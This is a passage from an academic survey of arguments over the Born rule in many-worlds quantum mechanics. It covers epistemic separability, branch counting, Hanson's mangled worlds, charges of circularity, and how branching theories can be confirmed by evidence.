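Dawid and Friederich (2019), in *Epistemic separability and Everettian branches*, deny that the quantum form of the principle is a special case of the general one. In their view, only the empirical success of quantum mechanics, which includes the use of the Born rule, could justify the quantum form. *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation* (2017) warns that a critic may accuse Sebens and Carroll of stipulating the result they need, and calls for a more fundamental reason to prefer their principle to indifference.

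The accusation has some merit. The reduced density matrix records the weights but not the number of branches. Someone who thinks the number of Alices matters will say that having three of them instead of two is a relevant change. Against that opponent, the principle assumes much of what is in dispute. Still, it isn't simply a restatement of the Born rule, since deriving the rule from it takes a proof.

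The best argument for the principle is that it accounts for the cases where indifference seems right. Sebens and Carroll strengthen it so that the location of each observer's surroundings in space and time is irrelevant too. Swapping Dr Evil's base with its perfect replica leaves the universe unchanged, so he must have the same credence in being in either. The stronger principle also covers cases where an observer is uncertain about both her branch and her location within it. Suppose Alice sleeps through a measurement in which up and down have equal weight. If the result is down, she wakes only on Monday. If it is up, she wakes on Monday and again on Tuesday, with no memory of Monday. Her credence in each of the three awakenings should be 1/3, so on waking she should have a credence of 2/3 in up. This is higher than its weight of 1/2 because she is also uncertain about the day.

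A supporter of indifference can therefore adopt the principle without giving up her view of the Dr Evil case, which she could not do with Wallace's premise of branching indifference. But someone could share her view of that case and still think that branches work differently.

### One Alice or two

The physicist Adrian Kent (2014), in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty*, attacks an earlier step. Before Alice looks, the state can be written in two ways:

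|ready⟩ (√(2/3) |up⟩ |E₁⟩ + √(1/3) |down⟩ |E₂⟩)

√(2/3) |ready⟩ |up⟩ |E₁⟩ + √(1/3) |ready⟩ |down⟩ |E₂⟩

Here E₁ and E₂ are the states of the surroundings. The two lines are equal, although |ready⟩ appears once in the first and twice in the second. Kent asks why we shouldn't say, as he finds simpler and more natural, that there is a single Alice who has not yet interacted with the particle and has no branch to be uncertain about. The version with reduced density matrices doesn't avoid the problem. If Alice's credence concerns whether the detector shows "up" in at least one branch, it should be 1. So it must concern whether the detector shows "up" in her branch, and that requires two Alices already.

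Sebens and Carroll accept that both descriptions are possible and assume that when the state branches anywhere, everything in the universe branches. Otherwise, they argue, whether something has split would depend on how we divide the world into parts. For example, a small piece of the detector may be in the same state in both branches, and whether it has split should not depend on whether we count it as part of the detector. Alice may distinguish two copies of herself because their futures will differ. This is a reasonable convention, but Kent wants there to be a fact that she is uncertain about. Saunders obtained two Alices before the measurement by rewriting the state in much the same way. Sebens and Carroll have a better case than Saunders because decoherence really has separated the rest of the laboratory, though not Alice herself.

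Kent also asks when the splitting happens. If a measurement in Andromeda splits Alice instantly, the time of the split depends on the frame of reference, because in relativity observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. Sebens and Carroll reply that the number of Alices may depend on the frame, but her credences don't, because nothing that happens in Andromeda changes her reduced density matrix. Gao (2025), in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, finds a further difficulty with pairs of entangled particles. If a distant measurement splits Bob along with everything else, each Bob has a particle in a definite local state, which no longer includes the amplitudes from which he should get his probabilities. Sebens and Carroll could reply that they count a branch's coefficient as part of its state, but Bob would not find that number in his laboratory.

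A thought experiment of Vaidman's avoids the dispute. Alice takes a sleeping pill and wakes in one of two identical rooms, depending on the result, which she isn't told. Her body is then in different places in the two branches, so there are two Alices on either description. This ensures that she is uncertain which branch she is in, but only in special experiments like this one.

In 2019, Kelvin McQueen and Vaidman argued for the Born rule without universal branching. Chua and Chen report that McQueen and Vaidman deny that Alice has split before she observes the result. Ridley (2025), in *Many Retrocausal Worlds*, identifies two principles behind their proof. Symmetry says that measurements at two physically identical places must have the same results. Local supervenience says that what an observer experiences in a region depends only on the physical state of that region. Suppose a particle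 has equal amplitudes to be at three identical places. By symmetry, the probability of finding it at each is 1/3. If someone then brings the second and third possibilities together at one place, with a weight of 2/3, nothing changes at the first place, so by local supervenience its probability is still 1/3. That leaves 2/3 for the other place. Ridley objects that the proof isn't general, because most results with equal amplitudes don't correspond to interchangeable places, and that the symmetry is an empirical fact which the basic postulates of quantum mechanics don't contain.

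### The charge of circularity

All these derivations, including the betting argument, start from branches. In *Measurement Outcomes and Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, the philosopher David Baker (2006) argues against Deutsch and Wallace that this already presupposes something like the Born rule. Decoherence never removes interference completely, so if we describe the surroundings by two exactly distinct states, the total state has four terms: the two expected branches and two leftovers of tiny weight. Everettians ignore the leftovers. In a theory with collapse, they could justify this by saying that the leftovers are very unlikely to occur. But in many worlds this justification would be circular, because they need branches to define probability and must already be entitled to ignore the leftovers to get branches.

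An Everettian can say that the actual state is very close to one with two perfect branches. Baker answers that closeness matters to physicists only because nearby states give similar statistics, which is again a claim about probability. He also considers the philosopher Wayne Myrvold's suggestion that a theory must make much the same predictions for states we can't tell apart. Baker agrees that a useful theory must do this, but says that an Everettian has to show that many worlds does. In many worlds, an event of tiny weight still happens in some branch, unlike an event of zero weight.

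Sebens and Carroll consider three versions of the charge. Some critics object to any use of reduced density matrices before probability enters. Sebens and Carroll answer that the definition is pure mathematics and that they derive its link to probability. Others object that textbooks justify describing a subsystem by its reduced density matrix on the grounds that this gives the correct measurement statistics, which come from the Born rule. Sebens and Carroll instead require that the description of a part determine how the part evolves when isolated, and that the descriptions of all the parts, together with the connections between them, determine the whole. Reduced density matrices meet both conditions, though Sebens and Carroll don't show that nothing else would. They offer no new answer to Baker's own version. They treat the existence of branches as a separate, metaphysical problem and assume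 that someone can solve it.

Steeger and Read argue that the derivations can avoid the circularity if Everettians first establish the conditions under which branches are isolated, which an agent should treat as certain, and only then ask what she is uncertain about. This order seems right, but it works only if Everettians can explain, without mentioning probability, why a tiny amplitude makes a tiny physical difference. The Schrödinger equation helps somewhat, because under it a small part of a state never grows at the expense of the rest. Baker would presumably ask why the size of an amplitude should matter to anyone inside a branch.

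### Uncertainty that comes too late

Physicists use the Born rule to predict results, but Alice's uncertainty begins only when the result exists. Albert complained that this is too late, and Ridley agrees. Sebens and Carroll admit that she has nothing to be uncertain about beforehand, but think she can still bet as if she were uncertain. In Once-or-Twice, suppose a $20 bet pays $50 if her particle is down. After the measurement, every Alice who hasn't looked assigns a credence of 1/2 to down, so she values the bet at $25 − $20 = $5 and is glad to have it. Alice should therefore accept in advance. This reasoning assumes that she should choose as her successors will wish, and Sebens and Carroll grant that nobody has yet stated a satisfactory principle to that effect. They reject Wallace's version, so they need a weaker one. They also need each successor to care only about her own branch, which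 Price disputes.

Baker raises a different problem about timing. Suppose the device kills Alice if the result is up. Any Alice who can wonder about the result knows that it was down, so nobody has a credence that matches the weight of up. Every experiment raises a milder form of this problem, because it has branches of tiny weight in which the observer falls apart. Baker concludes that probabilities must belong to branches and not to the people in them. On the general rule that Sebens and Carroll give, an observer divides her credence only among branches that contain someone in her position. The surviving Alice is therefore rightly certain of down, but there is still nobody whose credence in up should equal the Born rule's value.

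Ridley also rejects deriving a physical law from constraints on rational belief or action, because how nature behaves does not depend on what we consider rational. Sebens and Carroll do not claim otherwise. They say that the probabilities are not part of the laws, but that a rational person must still assign them if the separability principle is correct. This reply is adequate if the Born rule is only a guide to belief, but not if it is a law of physics, as Ridley holds, because it would then need a basis in the physics itself.

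## Answers that do not rest on rationality, and the question of evidence

If the Born rule does not come from principles of rational choice or belief, it might come from a physical process that Everettians have overlooked, or it might be a law that needs no derivation. In *The Born Probabilities*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) hopes for a physical process. Because a measurement carries the weights over unchanged, the probabilities seem to him to concern which part of the state Alice finds herself in. But there is an Alice in both parts, so he says he doesn't know what the probabilities are probabilities of and considers the problem open.

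The squaring makes the problem worse because it is the only non-linear rule in quantum mechanics. Amplitudes add, but the weight of a sum of amplitudes is generally not the sum of their weights. Yudkowsky also objects to calculating all the amplitudes and then asserting, from outside the mathematics, that weight is a "degree of existence". He would prefer a theory in which the amplitudes alone describe people who observe the right frequencies.

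Yudkowsky doesn't conclude that the rule requires new physics, because the number of observers in a state may not be linear either. Suppose one computer program simulates a conscious being as a sequence of numbers, and a second program computes the same numbers with minus signs. If the first simulation is conscious, the second should be too. But the two sequences add up to a string of zeros, and a program that only prints zeros presumably doesn't simulate a conscious being. He admits the analogy is inexact, but quantum amplitudes can cancel in this way. Linear physics could therefore lead to a non-linear rule about what observers see.

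### Mangled worlds

The economist Robin Hanson (2003) proposes in *When Worlds Collide* that larger branches can disrupt very small ones. Decoherence leaves a tiny amount of interference between branches. After enough splitting, some branches are so small that interference from larger ones can dominate what happens in them. Hanson calls these branches "mangled". Their observers may cease to exist, or may end up remembering events from a larger branch. If this happens to every branch below a certain weight, only the larger ones contain people with reliable records. Hanson counts those branches and gives each the same probability.

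The result depends on where the cutoff lies. Hanson needs it to be near the median of total weight, which is the size above which branches hold half the total weight. This is much greater than the size of the median branch, because the larger branches hold most of the weight.

A branch's weight is a product of many factors, one for each split in its past, so its logarithm is a sum of many terms. Over all branches, these logarithms should therefore roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Let x be the logarithm of a branch's weight, with mean μ and variance s². Multiplying the number of branches at each x by their weight, eˣ, gives another bell curve of the same width, moved up by s²:

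eˣ × exp(−(x − μ)²/2s²) ∝ exp(−(x − μ − s²)²/2s²)

The second curve peaks at the median of total weight. A curve is level at its peak, so near this point the number of branches times their weight is almost constant. Branches of twice the weight are therefore about half as common, and halving the cutoff roughly doubles the number of branches above it.

In the running example, if all other splitting affects both results alike, each down branch has an up counterpart of twice its weight. An up branch is therefore above the cutoff whenever its down counterpart is above half the cutoff. About twice as many down branches are above half the cutoff as are above the full cutoff, so two thirds of the surviving branches show up, as the Born rule requires. With the cutoff at the median branch, the share would be close to 1/2. If the cutoff were twice as far above the median on the logarithmic scale, the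 share would be about 4/5. In 2006 Hanson published a mathematical model of the process that reproduces the Born rule closely but not exactly.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested that a lottery winner could still improve her odds by splitting her branch many times after winning. This would work under ordinary branch counting. It should not work with Hanson's cutoff, because splitting a branch into ten equal parts makes ten times as many branches, each with a tenth of the weight, and the fraction that survives falls to about a tenth of what it was. The number of surviving branches therefore stays about the same. Hanson's proposal avoids a standard objection to branch counting without any principle about what Alice should care about.

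Hanson has not shown that mangling happens the way his proposal requires. The cutoff must be in the right place, and mangling must be sudden and irreversible, since nobody remembers living in a half-mangled world. He argues that calculations on familiar quantum systems could settle these points without new experiments. Yudkowsky also worried about the number of decoherence events in our past. He first thought the proposal implied that this number should be large, but Hanson pointed out in the comments that every split makes branches smaller, so surviving worlds should have had close to the fewest such events possible. It is unclear whether our world fits this. Yudkowsky put the chance that the proposal is right at under 50 per cent, though he knew of no alternative that seemed equally reductionist. Hanson estimated it at 1/4 to 1/3.

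Another commenter thought that the lack of a definite number of branches destroys the proposal. Hanson compares branch counts with entropy, which also depends on how finely one divides up physical states, yet gives reliable predictions. His result depends on the ratio of up branches to down branches, so the comparison would help if a finer division multiplied both by about the same factor. Wallace sees no reason to expect this. Even a definite count would not explain why each surviving branch deserves equal probability. As a third commenter remarked, Hanson seems to have replaced weight with number as the "degree of existence".

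In *Conquering Mount Everett*, Jake Khawaja defends branch counting as a rule for belief and regards its conflict with the Born rule as a problem for many worlds. On Khawaja's version, Alice should count the branches that exist when she observes the result. In Once-or-Twice, where only the up branch splits again, her credence in up should be 1/2 if she looks before Bob's measurement and 2/3 if she looks only afterwards, when two of the three branches contain up. This version avoids the inconsistency Wallace found in the simpler rule because she does not have to revise a credence about a result she has already seen.

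Khawaja's main argument is that this rule makes credences as accurate as possible. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth, where truth counts as 1 and falsehood as 0. If Alice has credence c in up, her total inaccuracy over the three branches is proportional to 2(1 − c)² + c², which is smallest when c = 2/3. But this sum counts each branch once. If we instead multiply each branch's inaccuracy by its weight, the total is smallest when her credence in up equals the combined weight of the up branches. We therefore cannot use accuracy to decide between counting and weighing, because we have to choose one of them before adding up the scores.

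### The Born rule as a law

One reader of Yudkowsky's post asked why we should not accept the squaring rule as a fundamental law, just as we accept the Schrödinger equation. Collapse theories similarly include the Born rule in their law of collapse, and physicists generally don't expect a deeper derivation.

In *Does Probability Require a Single History?*, Jonathan Baxter (2026) argues that an Everettian can do the same. On his account, the probability concerns which record a future observer will have, not which records will exist. Each later Alice has exactly one, and Baxter postulates that the probability of that record is its weight. In his analogy, a dealer shuffles the four aces and gives one to each of four players. The ace of spades is certain to be dealt, but each player has a 1/4 chance of receiving it.

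The card analogy separates two questions that a collapse theory lets us treat as one. But the cards are shuffled and the four players are distinct before the deal, whereas Alice is one person beforehand and nothing shuffles her successors. Baxter accepts these differences. He holds that each later Alice continues the earlier one in the same way as the survivor of a collapse would, and that the postulate plays the role of the shuffle. This makes the law consistent, but his opponents dispute whether it makes the number a probability.

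Emily Adlam and Jacob Barandes (2026), in *Against Many Worlds*, argue that it cannot. If 43 of the 100 marbles in a jar are red, they say, that fraction becomes a probability only when somebody draws a marble in a suitable way, and in many worlds nobody draws a branch. Baxter agrees that weights alone are not probabilities, which is why he adds a postulate. But he denies that a law of probability has to describe a selection, since each later observer has a single record even though nothing was selected.

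Adlam and Barandes also object that branches and observers emerge from the quantum state and are not basic ingredients of the theory. We therefore can't add postulates about them, just as we can't derive chairs from chemistry and then decree that the chairs are yellow. Baxter replies that a chair's colour is a physical feature that the chemistry already settles, whereas his postulate changes no physical feature of a record. The quantum state already fixes the record's weight, and he postulates only that this weight is a probability. His reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but the postulate is still an addition, and many Everettians prefer their theory precisely because it adds nothing to the Schrödinger equation. Adlam and Barandes also point out that physicists wanted to solve the measurement problem partly to keep observers out of the fundamental laws.

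### Updating in a branching world

It remains to explain why the observed frequencies should support a theory in which every sequence of results occurs. Many worlds does not gain support merely from making the observed sequence certain to exist. If it did, any ten results from a device with two equally weighted outcomes would favour many worlds over a single-world theory by 1,024 to 1.

To support her conjecture that the caring measure can take the place of chance in testing theories, Greaves adapts a standard argument about bets that guarantee a loss. For a simple version, suppose Alice gives a credence of 1/2 to each of two theories. Both say that the world branches, but the first gives up a weight of 2/3 and the second gives it 1/3. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating credences, seeing up should raise her credence in the first theory to

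(1/2 × 2/3) / (1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 2/3

Suppose she plans to raise it to 5/6 instead. Before the measurement, she sells for $40 a ticket that pays $60 if the first theory is true, and agrees to refund the $40 if the result is down. She also bets $5 at even odds on up. Both deals seem fair to her. The Alice who sees up then thinks the ticket is worth 5/6 of $60, so she buys it back for $50. She has lost $10 on the ticket and won $5 on the bet, while the Alice who sees down has refunded the $40 and lost $5 on the bet. Each is $5 poorer, whichever theory is true. Greaves holds that a loss in every branch is as bad as a certain loss in a single world, so Alice should update by Bayes' rule.

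Greaves admits that the argument has no force against someone who insists that the result is irrelevant to which theory is true and keeps her old credences. Such a person could price the ticket at $30 both before and after the measurement and avoid this loss. Sebens and Carroll accept that a reasonable Dr Evil can lose money in a similar way, so they could not treat such a loss as decisive. Adlam and Barandes deny that the loss is certain, because in some branches of tiny weight the other party spontaneously fails to collect. Dismissing those branches as improbable would again be circular.

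In a later paper, *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, Greaves extends decision theory to people who divide their credence between branching and single-world theories. She argues that the usual reasons for Bayesian updating then apply to both kinds of theory, whether or not Alice can be uncertain about her future. In *Everett and evidence*, Greaves and Wayne Myrvold (2008) defend a general account on which statistics can confirm a branching theory in the same way that they can confirm a theory of chance.

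### Kent's toy universes

Kent (2009), in *One world versus many*, tests that account on invented universes. In one, pressing a red button on a machine replaces the universe with two copies, one with a 0 on the machine's tape and one with a 1. The branches have no weights, but the inhabitants believe that they do and try to learn them by Greaves and Myrvold's method. After many presses, inhabitants who have seen 70 per cent zeros conclude that 0 has a weight of about 0.7. They know that others have seen different frequencies, but they estimate that those branches have little weight and so hardly matter. Inhabitants who have seen 20 per cent zeros conclude by the same reasoning that the weight is about 0.2. Everyone becomes confident of a weight that does not exist.

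People in a single world without laws of chance could also mistake a frequency for a probability. Kent thinks their error is less serious, because they don't have to dismiss other people's actual observations. An Everettian can reply that quantum weights, unlike these imaginary ones, exist and come from amplitudes that affect interference. To address this, Kent next imagines that the beings who run the universes write a number in the sky of each new copy. The numbers exist and add up as weights should, but they give nobody a reason to treat some observations as more important.

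Two further examples show how caring and evidence can differ. In the first, each press creates three copies with a 0 and one with a 1. After many presses, most copies have records with about 75 per cent zeros, so most inhabitants infer the correct weights of 3/4 and 1/4. In the second, each press creates one copy of each kind, but everyone in the copy with a 0 feels pleasure and pain three times as intensely, without noticing the change. This gives a reason to care three times as much about that copy, yet most inhabitants see about 50 per cent zeros and infer the wrong weights. Kent concludes that a good reason to care more about some branches need not be a reason to expect their results.

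Of Kent's cases, this one seems to me the most damaging to Greaves's proposal, because he grants her the caring measure. An Everettian could object that Kent judges success by counting inhabitants, which is possible in his universes but not in quantum mechanics. That would block the direct comparison, but it wouldn't show why success should be judged by weight instead.

Albert also argues, and Kent agrees, that even if it is rational to act as though the world were a certain way, it doesn't follow that the world is that way. Advice about bets doesn't explain why physicists found the frequencies they did. Hanson agrees that even if our ancestors should have cared most about our branch, we should still be surprised to find ourselves in it.

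Kent also suggests how a single-world theory could do without fundamental probabilities. It could treat the results as an unknown string of data and predict that the string cannot be compressed much below a certain length. For 3,000 results with about 2,000 ups, that length is roughly 2,755 binary digits, and the theory would fail if someone found a much shorter description. Many worlds cannot make this prediction, since every string occurs. Vincent Duhamel and Paul Raymond-Robichaud reply in *Guildenstern and Rosencrantz in Quantumland* (2011) that Kent's substitute for probability has conceptual problems of its own and that some of his worries about many worlds apply equally to a single world.

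### Is the betting theorem redundant?

Dawid and the philosopher Karim Thébault pose a dilemma for basing probability on Wallace's theorem about bets. Scientists ordinarily infer chances from frequencies. If Everettians may do so too, they can learn the probabilities from experiments and the theorem is redundant. If the frequencies support probabilities other than the weights, this inference conflicts with the theorem.

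March, in *Is the Deutsch Wallace theorem redundant*, rejects both halves of the dilemma. The paper also sets out the ordinary inference in mathematical form. After M ups in N trials, a person's credence that the chance of up is p becomes proportional to

pᴹ(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᴹ × (her earlier credence in p)

If N trials give M ups and N is large, the likelihood function for the chance of up is sharply concentrated around M/N. For example, 2,000 ups in 3,000 trials are more than 10⁷³ times as probable if that chance is 2/3 as they are if it is 1/2.

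The threat of conflict seems weaker than the threat of redundancy. The theorem specifies how to bet if many worlds is true and the amplitudes are known. If Alice expected 2,000 ups and saw 1,500, she could conclude that she was wrong about the amplitudes or the theory, rather than accept both and bet against the weights. The theorem also isn't redundant, because it offers an explanation of why the number estimated from frequencies should equal a weight, which the frequencies alone don't provide. But both answers assume that an unexpected frequency counts against a branching theory, so they need an account of evidence like Greaves and Myrvold's.

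### What most branches contain

Adlam and Barandes argue that no such account can succeed. To learn from experience, we have to assume that the future will resemble the past in relevant ways. This assumption might be true in a single world, but in many worlds every possible continuation follows every past, and they say that only very rare branches have the regularities that make learning possible. An Everettian could stipulate that we are in one of those branches and will remain there, but Adlam and Barandes argue that no observation could support this, since the same futures follow whatever we have seen.

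Baxter answers that "rare" assumes a way of counting. After 3,000 measurements in the running example, sequences with between 1,900 and 2,100 ups make up fewer than one in 10⁴⁷ of all possible sequences if each counts equally, but about 99.99 per cent of the total by weight. The existence of all the sequences doesn't require us to count them equally, and if weight is probability, Alice should confidently expect about 2,000 ups.

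He gives a similar answer about evidence. Two theories can agree that every sequence occurs and still assign different probabilities to a given observer recording a particular one. When Alice reads her own record, she learns that this sequence is hers, not only that it exists somewhere, so she can use those probabilities in Bayes' rule to compare the theories in the usual way.

Baxter concedes that Adlam and Barandes would be right about learning from experience if they had already ruled out his postulate. They also object that adding the Born rule as a postulate explains nothing. He replies that a collapse theory explains the observed frequencies in the same way, by a law that makes them highly probable, and doesn't explain the law either. The two theories do account for the frequencies equally well, but a collapse theorist can say what physical event the probability belongs to, whereas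 Baxter has to persuade his opponents that a probability can exist without such an event.
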